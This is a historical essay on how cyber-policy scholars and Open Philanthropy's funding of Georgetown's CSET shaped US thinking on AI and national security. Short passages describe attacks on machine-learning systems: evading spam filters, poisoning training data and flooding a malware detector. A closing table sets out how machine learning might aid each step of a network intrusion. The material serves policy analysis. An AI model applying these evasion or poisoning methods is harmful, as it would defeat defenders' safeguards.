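*Machine Learning for Policymakers* (Buchanan and Miller 2017) explained the technology to officials without technical training. Buchanan was then a postdoctoral fellow at the project, and Taylor Miller was a second-year medical student who had worked on health policy. The people they thanked for comments included Michael Sulmeyer, who led the project, and Tarun Chhabra, later Buchanan's colleague in the White House.

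They started with spam filters. An old-fashioned filter follows rules that a programmer wrote, so it might block every email with "cheap imported drugs" in the subject line but let through one that says "discounted imported drugs". A machine learning program works out its own rules from examples. In supervised learning, each example comes with the right answer, such as a label marking an email as spam. The program makes predictions, measures its error and adjusts its settings until it can't reduce the error further. In unsupervised learning, there are no labels, and the program looks for structure in the data, for instance by grouping a company's customers by similar tastes. In reinforcement learning, the program acts, receives rewards for some choices, and improves over many rounds. DeepMind, a company owned by Google, used this method to build a program that learned to play video games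 from only the screen and the score.

Buchanan and Miller emphasized data. They cited a 2001 paper by Michele Banko and Eric Brill, who found that the amount of training data affected accuracy more than the choice of method did. Governments could help, because much useful data was scattered or inaccessible. The share of American hospitals using electronic records rose from 9 percent in 2008 to 84 percent in 2015 after Congress promoted them, but hospitals still struggled to share them with one another.

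The paper discusses war at about the same length as health care. The Pentagon hoped AI would keep the American military ahead of its rivals, as nuclear weapons and precision-guided munitions once had. William Roper, who ran its Strategic Capabilities Office, expected American forces to spend the first day or two of a future war collecting data to train their systems before they began destroying enemy aircraft. Buchanan and Miller warned that military planners might come to see human approval as too slow, particularly against cyber attacks, and urged governments to consider the ethics first.

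The paper covers computer security in two pages. Hacking does more harm when the hacked system drives cars or fights wars, and learning systems also have their own weaknesses. In an exploratory attack, someone looks for an existing flaw. For example, a spammer might discover that a filter checks only dictionary words, and start misspelling words to get past it. In a causative attack, someone creates the flaw, usually by corrupting the training data.

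Buchanan and Miller made seven recommendations in the paper. The first was to investigate bias in systems already in use, such as the software that some American judges consulted when sentencing. They also wanted governments to study the ethics and effects of future uses, encourage industries to share data, hire people to publish and use government data, and pay for education and research. The last two recommendations were to support technology that protects privacy and security, and to study where algorithms could be made to explain their results. They did not advocate regulating machine learning programs.

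A specialist in health policy or civil rights could have written most of that list. Buchanan's theory of the security dilemma hardly figures in it, and the paper cites his book only in a footnote about speed and automation in cyber operations. The closest link to the theory is a question in the second recommendation about how other countries would approach military AI if the United States continued with its own plans. Buchanan and Miller left that question for governments to study.

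### The initiative and its guests

The project followed the paper with a formal research initiative, according to *Cyber Security Project Launches Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Dugas, 2018). Sulmeyer led the initiative, which held a panel in February 2018 on what machine learning meant for cybersecurity. Sameer Bhalotra, a former senior director for cybersecurity at the White House who by then ran the security company StackRox, headed the panel. The other speakers were a product director at Google, the head of security products at VMware, and the director of an IBM center on the business of government. Ash Carter, the former defense secretary who directed the Belfer Center, opened the event.

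The panel had no academic AI researcher and nobody from the Oxford and Cambridge institutes that studied the risks of advanced AI. The speakers discussed new threats, the resulting policy questions, and how people and machines could work together in national defense. They also encouraged openness in machine learning research and software. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, published the same month, was more cautious about openness and raised the possibility of assessing some research for risks before publishing it.

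The project promised a research agenda on AI in national defense within months. Sulmeyer and Buchanan later moved to Georgetown, where the work continued with a much larger budget.

The Belfer Center also co-sponsored a public forum that February with Jason Matheny, director of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays universities and companies to do research for US intelligence agencies. Eric Rosenbach, a former Pentagon official who had overseen Cyber Command, interviewed him. In the center's transcript, *The Public Policy Challenges of Artificial Intelligence*, they repeatedly discuss the overlap between AI and hacking.

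Matheny described CAUSE, a program that forecast cyber attacks using chatter on hacker forums, black-market prices for malware, and employees' complaints to their help desks. Attackers could adapt by flooding such a system with one kind of malware until it learned to detect that kind, then sending the real attack in another form. He called this a "machine deception arms race" and expected the intersection of policy, cybersecurity and machine learning to get very busy over the next decade.

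Matheny said that before IARPA funded a program, its staff asked how an enemy could use the technology against the United States and under what conditions they would regret creating it. They tried to choose research that would help defenders more than attackers. One example was training a system on encrypted data, which would protect privacy and make it harder to corrupt the data or reconstruct it from the finished model. A cyber strategist would recognize this approach as an attempt to shift the offense-defense balance, though Matheny applied the same questions to the biosciences.

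Rosenbach asked Matheny to choose among three recent statements. Vladimir Putin had said that whoever led in AI would rule the world, Elon Musk had replied that competition for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war, and Mark Zuckerberg had called Musk's talk of doomsday irresponsible. Matheny asked for a fourth option and said he worried less about machines turning against people than about programs that did the wrong thing because someone had specified the task badly or a sensor had given them faulty data. Russia's Perimeter system alarmed him most, because it automated part of the decision to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

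He also told the students that the country had "nothing close to the pipeline of expertise" it would need in both policy and machine learning, and that think tanks like Belfer should start building one. He founded CSET at Georgetown less than a year later.

### Buchanan's testimony

Buchanan's *Prepared Testimony* to the House Oversight Committee, dated April 18, 2018, dealt with privacy, cybersecurity and the economy. He said that modern AI rests on "a triad of pillars": data, computing power and learning algorithms. For many policy purposes, he said, data was the most vital of the three to understand, but the idea, which he published in a longer version in 2020 as the AI triad, later became closely associated with computing power and with controls on the chips that supply it. Two months before the testimony, Matheny had given the Harvard audience the same three components and had called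 data and computing about equally responsible for recent progress.

Because Buchanan put data first, he saw privacy as the main policy problem. Much of the data that might improve AI was personal. Companies and agencies had a growing incentive to collect it, and hackers could steal it. He recommended techniques such as differential privacy, which hides any one person's information while keeping a large data set useful.

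In 2016, automated systems attacked and defended against one another at a hacking conference, in a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Buchanan was careful about cybersecurity, saying nobody knew whether automation would eventually favor hackers or defenders. Clarke and Knake had been much surer about their fifteen-minute catastrophe eight years earlier.

Buchanan then raised AI safety, which he defined as research to keep AI systems aligned with their designers' intentions and free of unanticipated threats. He said the problem was subtler than in the *Terminator* films and too often neglected. For further reading he cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper led by Dario Amodei, and a list of research topics from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with AI risk. By the spring of 2018, a cyber policy scholar was presenting AI safety researchers' ideas to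 Congress as a more general security concern.

### Allen and Chan's four earlier technologies

IARPA had already asked for a study of AI and national security, and the Belfer Center published it in July 2017, separately from the Cyber Security Project. Allen (2017) and Taniel Chan wrote the 132-page report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, for Matheny. Joseph Nye, who had co-chaired CNAS's large study of cyber policy, advised them. The report is much more about war and power than Buchanan and Miller's guide is.

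Allen and Chan chose four technologies that had transformed military affairs: nuclear weapons, aerospace, cyber and biotechnology. They assessed how well governments had managed each one, and used the same measures to build a profile of AI. Their three goals for American policy were to keep the country's technological lead, support peaceful and commercial use, and limit the risk of catastrophe.

Cyber did fairly well by these standards. The United States had the largest and most advanced digital industry in the world, which Allen and Chan called an enormous advantage, and it had kept its lead despite strained relations between the government and technology companies. It had also avoided a major attack on its infrastructure, but they credited luck and deterrence for that, so its management of catastrophic risk was less convincing than its good record.

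Allen and Chan expected AI to affect national security at least as much as the earlier technologies had, and to put dangerous capabilities within reach of more people. Delivery drones could let weak states and armed groups carry out precise long-range strikes. Long network intrusions, which then took skilled teams, might become largely automated and easy to buy on the black market. Convincing audio and video forgeries would get cheaper. Companies and universities were doing most of the research, and private funding far exceeded the government's. AI might combine the destructiveness of nuclear weapons, which had been expensive and rare, with the low cost of hacking tools, which had seldom killed anyone.

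Allen and Chan drew five lessons from the four cases.

| Lesson | Evidence from earlier technologies | What they concluded about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Radical technology produces radical policy ideas | The measures that governments considered in the early decades of nuclear weapons | Some governments will adopt extraordinary measures |
| Arms races are sometimes unavoidable, but governments can manage them | An 1899 treaty banned armed aircraft, and countries fought in the air in the First World War anyway | Safe management is a realistic aim, and a ban on all military AI is not |
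| Governments must both promote and restrain business | Britain sold Rolls-Royce Nene jet engines to the Soviet Union, which copied them for its fighters | Policymakers have to serve both commercial and security interests |
| Safety needs formal goals and adequate resources | Safety improved in all four cases when governments created organizations for it and funded them | The United States should consider dedicated AI-safety organizations |
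| The national interest changes with the technology | The United States gave up biological weapons as they became cheaper and simpler to make | Research funding should steer AI toward forms that suit American interests |

Allen and Chan made eleven recommendations. Several would have expanded the work of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, with war games focused on AI, heavy investment in ways to defeat an enemy's AI systems, and more money for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology companies on behalf of the intelligence agencies. Allen and Chan also proposed that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies set up organizations devoted to AI safety, and that DARPA fund research on systems that fail safely. The National Security Council and the State Department would study which uses of AI the United States should try to restrict by treaty.

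On safety, they wanted the new organizations to have skilled staff and enough authority to win disputes inside the bureaucracy. This recommendation came from studying how agencies behave, and it was more specific than most writing on AI risk at the time.

The press paid more attention to the weapons. The Washington Times (2017) wrote that AI could ultimately destroy humanity and listed robot assassins, driverless car bombs and swarms of exploding drones.

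### How far the comparison holds

Cyber policy supplied one case in four, and two of Allen and Chan's inferences from it deserve a closer look.

The first was that a government can stay ahead even when it gets along badly with industry. Cyber policy offers some support for this. After Edward Snowden's leaks, American companies encrypted more of their traffic, and in 2016 Apple fought the FBI in court over a locked iPhone. The NSA still remained one of the most capable intelligence agencies in the world, because its own hackers could exploit a company's product without the company's approval. AI gives governments less independence. A military that wants the best model has to buy it from the company that trained it or match that company's spending and staff. In June 2018, after thousands of employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that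 used AI to analyze drone footage. The Pentagon could not make Google's engineers do the work, although it could find other suppliers.

The second inference was that luck and deterrence explain why nobody had carried out a major attack on American infrastructure. Explanations for something that did not happen are hard to test. If the country was lucky, it should strengthen its power grid, whereas if deterrence worked, it should keep making credible threats. The cyber skeptics would add that such attacks are hard to carry out and achieve less than people fear. Slayton's study of Stuxnet supports them, as do the 2015 and 2016 attacks that cut off electricity in parts of Ukraine, where engineers restored power within hours.

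Allen and Chan's forecast of automated hacking makes the difficulty of attacks important. If the skill that a serious attack requires has helped to protect the grid, software that supplies the skill removes that protection. Deterrence would not replace it, because a threat of retaliation means little to a black-market customer whom nobody can identify. Allen and Chan's prediction is therefore more alarming on the skeptics' account of the past than on their own.

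A larger problem is that Allen and Chan looked only at technologies that had already transformed war, so their comparison could not show that AI would do the same. All four cases concern American national security, but the government's role varied greatly. It built the atomic bomb itself and was the aerospace industry's most important customer for decades. Biotechnology and computing developed largely in universities and companies, as AI has, so they are better guides to managing a commercial industry. Four cases are too few to separate the effects of a technology from those of its period, and the lesson about arms races relies heavily on one failed treaty.

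Some lessons hold up better than others. The advice to give safety organizations money and authority is based on all four cases and would also make sense for a civilian technology. The Nene engine case is a good warning that a commercial sale can arm a rival, although it comes from aerospace rather than cyber policy.

Allen soon argued for a wider comparison with Michael Horowitz, Elsa Kania and Paul Scharre in CNAS's *Strategic Competition in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The report compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to any particular weapon, and looks for precedents in the industrial revolutions. The Belfer report had already suggested that AI could start a new industrial revolution and let small countries become unusually powerful, but its cases did not include an earlier industrial revolution.

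### Early objections to the "AI arms race"

Allen and Chan had treated arms races as something to manage. Within months, Putin's remark and China's plan had made "AI arms race" a common phrase. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2018), which briefed Congress on military AI, mentions both in its first paragraph. It also says that analysts disagreed widely about how much AI would matter in combat, and that a few expected it to have hardly any effect.

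In early 2018, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who worked on the future of AI at Cambridge, published "An AI Race for Strategic Advantage", one of the first full critiques of the race framing. They distinguished between the dangers of talking about a race, having one, and somebody winning it. Talk alone could encourage governments to treat AI as a matter of national rivalry and make it harder to discuss safety across borders. A real race would tempt developers to neglect precautions, and a victory could leave the winner with too much power. They suggested describing AI as a shared project that could benefit everyone.

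Kania accepted that the great powers were competing over military AI, but argued in *The Pursuit of AI Is More Than an Arms Race* (Defense One, 2018) that the debate needed a different framing. In November 2018, Remco Zwetsloot, Helen Toner and Jeffrey Ding reviewed Kai-Fu Lee's *AI Superpowers* in *Foreign Affairs* and warned against assuming that any gain for China must be a loss for the United States.

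Heather Roff made the most direct criticism of the "arms race" label in a 2019 essay, calling it inaccurate and potentially dangerous. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) introduced her essay by saying that AI is many technologies, that most of their uses are probably not military, and that comparisons with the nuclear arms race are misleading.

The arms-race label can be criticized as inaccurate or as dangerous, and the two complaints are separate. One reason to think it is inaccurate is how little armed forces spend on AI. Scharre later told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that AI made up roughly 1 percent of the US defense budget, and that countries were really competing over which military could adopt the technology best. But the label could be dangerous even if it were partly right. In CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019), Scharre wrote that the arms-race story is wrong about where the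 risk lies and creates new risks. In a fuller explanation, published by CNAS in 2021, he agreed with Roff that AI is not a weapon but added that governments that believe they are racing may skimp on testing. An unsafe system could then cause an accident or escalate a conflict that nobody wanted.

The label also had defenders. CSET's *Mainframes*, a study of how writers frame AI, cites a 2020 article in which Crispin Rovere argued that the AI race is an arms race. Defenders could fairly point out that the Pentagon was already using algorithms against the Islamic State, and that a country can compete over a general-purpose technology and its military uses at the same time.

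Cyber policy contributed little to this debate. Scharre specialized in weapons and Kania in China, while Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh worked at institutes concerned with AI's long-term effects. The security dilemma would have fitted their argument, but they could make it without Buchanan's version of the concept.

People still disagree about whether to call AI development an arms race. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepted that AI developers are moving fast and say they are racing, but denied that this is clearly an arms race. She thought it was not obvious that going fast helps even the country or company that does it.

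## The founding of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy awarded Georgetown University $55 million over five years to open the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Jason Matheny would direct. The grant funded the pipeline of experts that Matheny had called for at Harvard. It was about a third of what Hewlett spent on its Cyber Initiative over ten years, and Open Philanthropy filed it under risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

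Muehlhauser, who had investigated the grant for the foundation, announced it on February 28 in *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (2019). The same day, Georgetown University called the new center the largest in the United States devoted to AI and policy. Matheny said that demand for policy analysis of AI had grown much faster than supply, so the center would try to close that gap before taking on other technologies.

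Open Philanthropy added $8 million in January 2021 and another grant that August, which it recorded as $38.9 million over three years. CSET announced the August grant as a $42 million increase that brought the total to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Dewey Murdick, by then CSET's director, said "the first funding was basically a risk" and credited the grants with freeing researchers from short-term deliverables.

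A foundation worried about AI gave CSET nearly twenty times as much as Hewlett, the leading funder of cyber policy. Hewlett gave $5 million over five years for CyberAI, the center's project on cybersecurity and AI. Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* records another $300,000 from the Cyber Initiative in December 2023, and Hewlett gave $275,000 in October 2024, after the initiative had closed.

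### The founding team

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University*, the foundation's account of the first grant, describes eight members of the founding team.

| Founder | First post at CSET | Earlier work | Field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Director | Directed IARPA; worked for many years in global health | Intelligence research |
| Dewey Murdick | Director of data science | Managed programs at IARPA; chief analytics officer at the Department of Homeland Security; ran science analytics at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, a philanthropy | Intelligence research |
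| William Hannas | Lead analyst | The CIA's main analyst of Chinese science and technology in its open-source branch; taught Chinese and Korean | China analysis |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy and plans | Advised on AI policy at Open Philanthropy; studied China's AI industry in Beijing | AI-risk philanthropy |
| Tessa Baker | Director of operations | Surveyed business leaders for Gartner, a research firm; consulted for federal agencies | Operations |
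| Ben Buchanan | Faculty fellow | Wrote *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*; taught at Georgetown | Cyber policy |
| Jamie Baker | Distinguished fellow | Fifteen years as a judge on the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces; served on the National Security Council staff | National security law |
| Michael Sulmeyer | Senior fellow | Ran Harvard's Cyber Security Project; planned cyber policy at the Pentagon | Cyber policy |

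Two of the eight, Buchanan and Sulmeyer, came from cyber policy, and both had worked at the Harvard project. They joined as fellows, while the people who set the budget, hired the staff and planned the research came from the intelligence agencies, philanthropy and consulting, so CSET was not simply the Harvard project with more money. Two other founders came from IARPA, and they were the center's first two directors. Sulmeyer was not purely a cyber specialist, since he had earlier worked at the Pentagon on arms control and on keeping relations with Russia and China stable. The foundation described only part of the team, so a full list might change the proportions, though not who was in charge.

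Matheny's own concerns predated his interest in hacking. In a 2017 interview for the Computer History Museum's *How IARPA's Technologies Are Protecting the National Security of the United States*, he named the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, which includes a well-known argument about the importance of future generations, as his favorite book. His favorite advice was Nick Bostrom's "maxipok" rule, which is to maximize the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. He said that biological risks kept him up at night.

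Open Philanthropy wrote that he shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, the central idea of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out which causes help others most. The charity Founders Pledge made CSET one of four recommendations in a report on protecting the long-term future, according to *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Cyber policy programs did not usually attract donors with these aims.

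### The funder's case

Open Philanthropy expected governments to intervene in AI more often as the technology advanced. It could not foresee which decisions would matter, so it wanted officials to have good advice before they had to decide. It also thought that national security officials were already focusing on technological superiority and mistaking it for security.

Open Philanthropy argued that staying ahead of China or Russia does nothing to prevent accidents or address "emergent effects", which appear only when the parts of a system interact. Its examples of such effects were arms races and "use it or lose it" first strikes, in which a government attacks because it expects to lose the chance. The foundation counted accidents and emergent effects among the most important risks from advanced AI, and thought that single-mindedly pursuing superiority could make both much worse.

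The foundation said that it shared this view with *Technology Roulette* (2018), a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, who had been Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton. Danzig never appeared on CSET's staff list, but he had worked on cyber policy for years, so the case for CSET drew some support from that field.

### Danzig's route from hacking to accidents

In *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, Danzig (2014) explained why computer networks stay insecure however much people spend on protecting them. According to the summary in Just Security's *New Cybersecurity Primer by the Center for a New American Security*, he traced the weaknesses to the features that make the systems useful. Connections that let colleagues work together also let intruders in. Storing data in one place is efficient but lets a thief take far more at once. Complicated software can do more, but it contains more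 flaws and makes intrusions harder to notice. A system that follows instructions will also follow a small malicious change to them.

If the danger is inseparable from the benefit, becoming much safer requires giving up some of the benefit. For functions on which national security depends, Danzig recommended simpler systems that do less, combined with people and non-digital equipment so that no single failure would be fatal. At a minimum, he argued, insecure computers should never leave the country unwilling to make a fundamental security decision or unable to carry it out. He also wanted companies to report attacks and near misses voluntarily, as the aviation industry does.

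Part of the paper was about nuclear weapons. Mutually assured destruction depends on each side's confidence that it could retaliate, and by 2014 warning and command systems ran on computers that an enemy might have broken into. Danzig called the result "mutually unassured destruction", or MUD, and suggested that the United States, Russia and China agree to keep their hackers out of one another's nuclear command systems. In *Inherent Cyber Insecurity and Our National Security*, a talk at a 2015 conference of security engineers, he repeated that cyber insecurity could not be eliminated.

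*Technology Roulette* extended the argument to AI, synthetic biology and autonomous systems. Drawing on experience with nuclear weapons, aviation and digital systems, Danzig argued that new technologies will lead to accidents, emergent effects and sabotage because they are complex and opaque and interact with one another in ways their makers have not seen before. In his account, deterrence, the usual justification for technological superiority, can discourage deliberate attacks but not accidents. Other countries soon copy whatever the leader invents, and many of them will spend less on safety. As these technologies spread, failures become more likely, and a pathogen or computer virus that escapes in one country can do damage in another. Danzig concluded that the American military should expect its progress toward superiority to increase the risk of losing control.

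Breaking Defense's *Why A ‘Human In The Loop’ Can’t Control AI* (2018) combined an interview with Danzig and examples from his work and elsewhere. The best historical example is August 1914, when Germany's mobilization plans depended on railway timetables so intricate that the generals told the Kaiser he could not fight Russia without also attacking France. Danzig used the First World War to illustrate an emergent effect because no single railway, telegraph or artillery piece caused this constraint.

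The article also describes a cyber version of the same pressure. Attackers write a cyber weapon for particular flaws in a particular target, so they may have to "use it or lose it" when the enemy starts fixing those flaws. The phrase comes from nuclear strategy, where the worry was that a first strike would destroy missiles on the ground. With cyber weapons, a software update can create the same pressure without an attack.

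Danzig was especially doubtful about the Pentagon's standard reassurance that a person would always make the final decision to use lethal force. Officers in a modern battle see the enemy mostly through screens. If the machine that recommends an action also supplies all the information about it, the person approving it can't check the recommendation independently. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot missile battery misidentified a British jet as hostile, and the operators did not overrule the computer in time to save the crew. *Breaking Defense* described a hypothetical case closer to cyber policy, in which an AI wrongly blames Russia for a North Korean attack on the American power grid and the president decides whether to retaliate based on that error.

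Danzig's later view was consistent with his 2014 paper, although he appeared to have changed his mind. In the paper he had wanted people in the system as a safeguard because they were outside its digital part, where a hacker could not reach them. Someone who can only confirm what a screen displays depends on the digital part, and so does not provide that safeguard.

Danzig's 2018 recommendations followed the earlier paper fairly closely. He wanted the armed forces to plan for accidents and to design systems that fail gracefully and recover quickly. His main evidence that they had to do this early came from cyber policy. Engineers had built the internet with little thought for security, and decades of expensive repairs had not made up for it. He also wanted the United States to help its opponents avoid accidents, through shared reporting systems, contingency plans, norms and treaties.

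The report reprinted the full list of questions that IARPA asked before starting a program, which Matheny had described at Harvard. One was how long a rival country, or a terrorist group with al Qaeda's resources, would need to turn the technology into a weapon. In The Cipher Brief's *Getting the Intelligence Edge with High Risk, High Payoff Research*, Matheny connected these questions with living in "an era of leaks". Another question on the list was how foreign intelligence services might misinterpret the program. This is the security dilemma applied to research programs, and Buchanan had made much the same point about network intrusions. Matheny didn't necessarily learn it from him, since strategists had worried about misread military programs throughout the Cold War.

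### How strong the argument is

Danzig's reasoning is most convincing about accidents. The United States took great care with its nuclear arsenal and still had many accidents, on which deterrence had no bearing. In 1954, an American test at Bikini Atoll produced a much larger explosion than the bomb's designers predicted and exposed more than 600 people to fallout.

The claim that pursuing superiority increases risk is weaker, because it assumes that American progress speeds up everyone else's. If China would have built a system anyway, American restraint would not prevent a Chinese accident, and it might leave the less careful country ahead. Danzig also admitted that nobody could reliably estimate the risks he described. Without an estimate, neither he nor Open Philanthropy could show that the added danger of accidents outweighed what superiority contributed to deterrence. His conclusion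 was modest and easier to defend than a call for the Pentagon to give up its lead. He accepted the reasons for wanting a lead and asked for more attention to what could go wrong in pursuing it.

Open Philanthropy's use of the report was also a little circular, because the foundation had paid for it. In August 2017 it gave CNAS $260,000 so that Danzig could finish a manuscript he had drafted, hold a workshop and give about four speeches to military and intelligence officials. Open Philanthropy's *Center for a New American Security* records another $400,352 in September 2018 to spread the ideas, including to security officials abroad. Toner investigated the 2017 grant for the foundation and was on CSET's founding team less than two years later. According to CNAS, IARPA program manager Jeff Alstott spoke at the report's launch in June 2018.

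So the report is not independent support for the foundation's opinion. But the foundation did not buy that opinion, because Danzig had a draft before the grant and had published much of the reasoning in 2014. The foundation found a respected insider who already agreed with it, and its grants helped him reach generals who would not have listened to a foundation in San Francisco.

### Danzig's later writing

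Danzig later wrote a paper for CSET, published in January 2022, that treated markets and bureaucracies as older kinds of artificial intelligence. He argued that markets, bureaucracies and modern AI all handle more information than a person can by reducing the world to narrow inputs, such as prices, forms or bits, and then looking for patterns.

Three years later, Danzig returned to the subject of hacking with a different emphasis. In *Artificial Intelligence, Cybersecurity, and National Security*, a paper for RAND, Danzig (2025) warned officials that they urgently needed to prepare for AI's effects on cybersecurity. He explained his reasons in a July 2025 ChinaTalk interview, *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*. AI automates both finding and repairing software flaws, and specialists disagree about whether attackers or defenders will gain more, but Danzig thought it mattered more who moved first.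 He argued that a country that gets the best tools early can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also plant ways into an opponent's systems and use them to deter an attack. The advantage is large but "perishable", because others soon have similar tools. He said the Pentagon had already been alerted to the importance of AI and now needed to act.

Danzig, who had warned against equating superiority with security, was now urging the Pentagon to hurry. The two positions are partly compatible. Repairing one's own software quickly threatens nobody, and Danzig had recommended this kind of preparation in 2014. Planting hidden access in a rival's networks is harder to reconcile with his warning, because a rival that found it would be uncertain about the motive, which is the problem at the center of Buchanan's book.

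Danzig was aware of the danger. In the same interview, he imagined a sudden cyber attack by an opponent's AI system and asked how people would respond if they couldn't tell whether it was deliberate, a malfunction, or something like a leak from a biology laboratory. But he did not explain how the United States could plant access for deterrence without making such a misreading more likely.

### The foundation's doubts

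Open Philanthropy published its reservations along with the grant. It said that giving useful advice about emerging technology is hard, and that in 2019 the benefits and risks of advanced AI were speculative and poorly understood, so the project might be premature. The foundation still called the grant an excellent bet within its "hits-based" approach, which accepts many failures for the sake of a few very large successes.

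Open Philanthropy also worried that heavy government involvement in AI, especially regulation, could come too early and do harm. It thought a prominent center on AI and security might bring this about simply by drawing attention to the subject. A badly designed early rule might be hard to undo, which may explain why a foundation that feared catastrophic accidents was also wary of regulation. Open Philanthropy trusted Matheny's team to share its caution and to communicate carefully.

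The last specific reservation the foundation wrote down was that it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. He left for the White House in 2021, and that August, with Murdick in charge, CSET received its second-largest grant. By then the center had more than 50 full-time staff and had published over 120 reports, so the foundation could judge it on more than its founder's reputation.

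### The founding aims and what CSET became known for

The center's stated goals were to track technology in countries that interested American policymakers, to write reports and briefings with practical options, and to prepare people for policy jobs. None of these goals mentioned accidents. For its first two years, the center planned to focus particularly on national competitiveness and the movement of talent and knowledge between countries. Georgetown also promised a key focus on ethics in its announcement.

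CSET became known in Washington mostly for the competitive part of this plan, through detailed research into Chinese AI, the supply of foreign students and engineers, and the machines and factories that make advanced chips. Its work on chips helped lay the groundwork for American export controls. CSET also studied safety. Toner and Zachary Arnold published a report on AI accidents in 2021, and other papers explained to officials why AI systems fail. But officials already wanted to know how far ahead of China the United States was, and they were less interested in hearing that this lead would not protect it.

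Open Philanthropy funded CSET out of concern about accidents and races, but from the start the center's work plan was about measuring competitors. The two aims may be compatible if a country with a comfortable lead takes the time to test its systems properly, while one that fears losing cuts corners. Danzig's report gives reason to doubt this, because he expected rivals to copy new technology quickly, which would make the lead short. Open Philanthropy had objected only to pursuing superiority single-mindedly, which left CSET plenty of room to study it.

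The government's first major intervention to draw on CSET's research restricted what American companies could sell abroad. It placed few restrictions on AI developers in the United States, so CSET's early work did not lead to the regulation the foundation had feared.

CSET succeeded in its aim of preparing people for government. Its report *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021) opened with a mission statement about preparing "a generation of policymakers, analysts, and diplomats". A month later, the center had former staff at the National Security Council, in the White House science office and in Congress. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) describes the center's role much as its founders did, as supplying decision-makers with data-driven analysis.

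Several of the founders also took posts elsewhere. Matheny and Buchanan both joined the White House in 2021. As president of RAND, Matheny testified to a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity in 2023 (Matheny 2023, *Artificial Intelligence*). RAND published Danzig's paper two years later. Toner joined OpenAI's board in 2021 and voted to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Sulmeyer returned to his original subject and became the Pentagon's first assistant secretary for cyber policy in 2024.

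## How CSET's cyber researchers described the threat from AI

CSET's cyber specialists worked in a project called CyberAI, which Hewlett supported with $2 million in 2019 and another $3 million in 2022. In 2020 and 2021 they published forecasts about AI, hacking and propaganda that were specific enough to check against what hackers and propagandists later did.

### Buchanan's agenda

When CSET (2019) announced the first grant, Buchanan, who led the project, said it would study four dimensions of cyber operations: speed, offensive power, defensive potential and accident risk. He said automation could speed up attacks and help them spread, but AI that detected intruders better could make hacking much less dangerous. He complained of "a lot of hype" and wanted the project to cut through it.

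Buchanan testified about AI and cybersecurity to a House subcommittee that autumn. In a column after the hearing, *The Future of AI and Cybersecurity*, he put the security of AI systems first, citing Matheny's estimate that only about 1 percent of spending on AI research went to security. He thought hackers mostly did not need AI yet. Some of the most damaging attacks on record had relied on ordinary automation, including Russia's 2017 NotPetya attack, which cost its victims at least $10 billion.

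In May 2020, Buchanan's *A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* turned these topics into a list of questions for officials and scholars. It divided them into offense, defense, adversarial learning (the weaknesses of machine learning systems and their data) and overarching questions about influence campaigns, accidents and stability between states.

The questions about offense followed the "kill chain", a list of the steps in an intrusion that researchers at the defense company Lockheed Martin had published in 2010. The list helps defenders because they can stop an attack at any step. According to CSET, Buchanan asked how far machine learning would "reshape or supercharge this kill chain". He saw reasons for concern but also for doubt, since people working with existing automation were already effective. He worried that operators would adopt machine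 learning features without understanding them. He also worried that fast-moving operations would force officials to decide on incomplete information and lead them to misread an opponent, a concern that came almost directly from *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*.

John Bansemer, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who had worked for the Director of National Intelligence, later took over the project. Other members had less background in cyber strategy. CSET's *Can AI Write Disinformation* describes the careers of three. Andrew Lohn was an electrical engineer who had studied AI and cybersecurity at RAND. Katerina Sedova had led engineering teams at Microsoft, worked on disinformation for a NATO center and advised a senator on cybersecurity. Micah Musser had studied political theory at Georgetown.

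### Machine learning and the steps of an intrusion

In the project's first large study, *Automating Cyber Attacks*, Buchanan, Bansemer and colleagues (2020) asked what machine learning might do for attackers and how much of the excitement about it was hype. They went through the kill chain in six steps. At each step, they described the automation hackers already had, then considered whether machine learning would improve on it.

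| Step | What attackers do | What machine learning might add |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Choose people and machines to target | Pick out the people who are easiest to deceive |
| Weaponization | Find a software flaw and write code to exploit it | Search for flaws more efficiently |
| Delivery | Get the code into the victim's system, often by email | Write convincing messages in many languages |
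| Command and control | Send instructions to the code | Make the messages look like normal traffic |
| Pivoting | Move from the first machine to others | Plan a route without a human operator |
| Actions on objective | Steal, lock or destroy | Control the timing and severity of sabotage |

The two attacks on Ukraine's power grid showed how much ordinary automation could do. In 2015, Russian hackers took over the controls and operated them by hand, with a separate person for each substation, and seemed to be working out how to cause a blackout as they went. A year later, they had code that could find the circuit breakers and switch them off by itself. Neither these attacks nor the NotPetya malware needed machine learning, and Buchanan and colleagues concluded that most attackers had no obvious reason to adopt it.

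They saw three other obstacles: machine learning systems were themselves open to attack, few people understood both machine learning and hacking, and the systems needed a great deal of data. For example, an attacker who wanted to train a program to imitate a company's emails would need those emails, and would probably have to break into the company to get them, which would make the program largely unnecessary.

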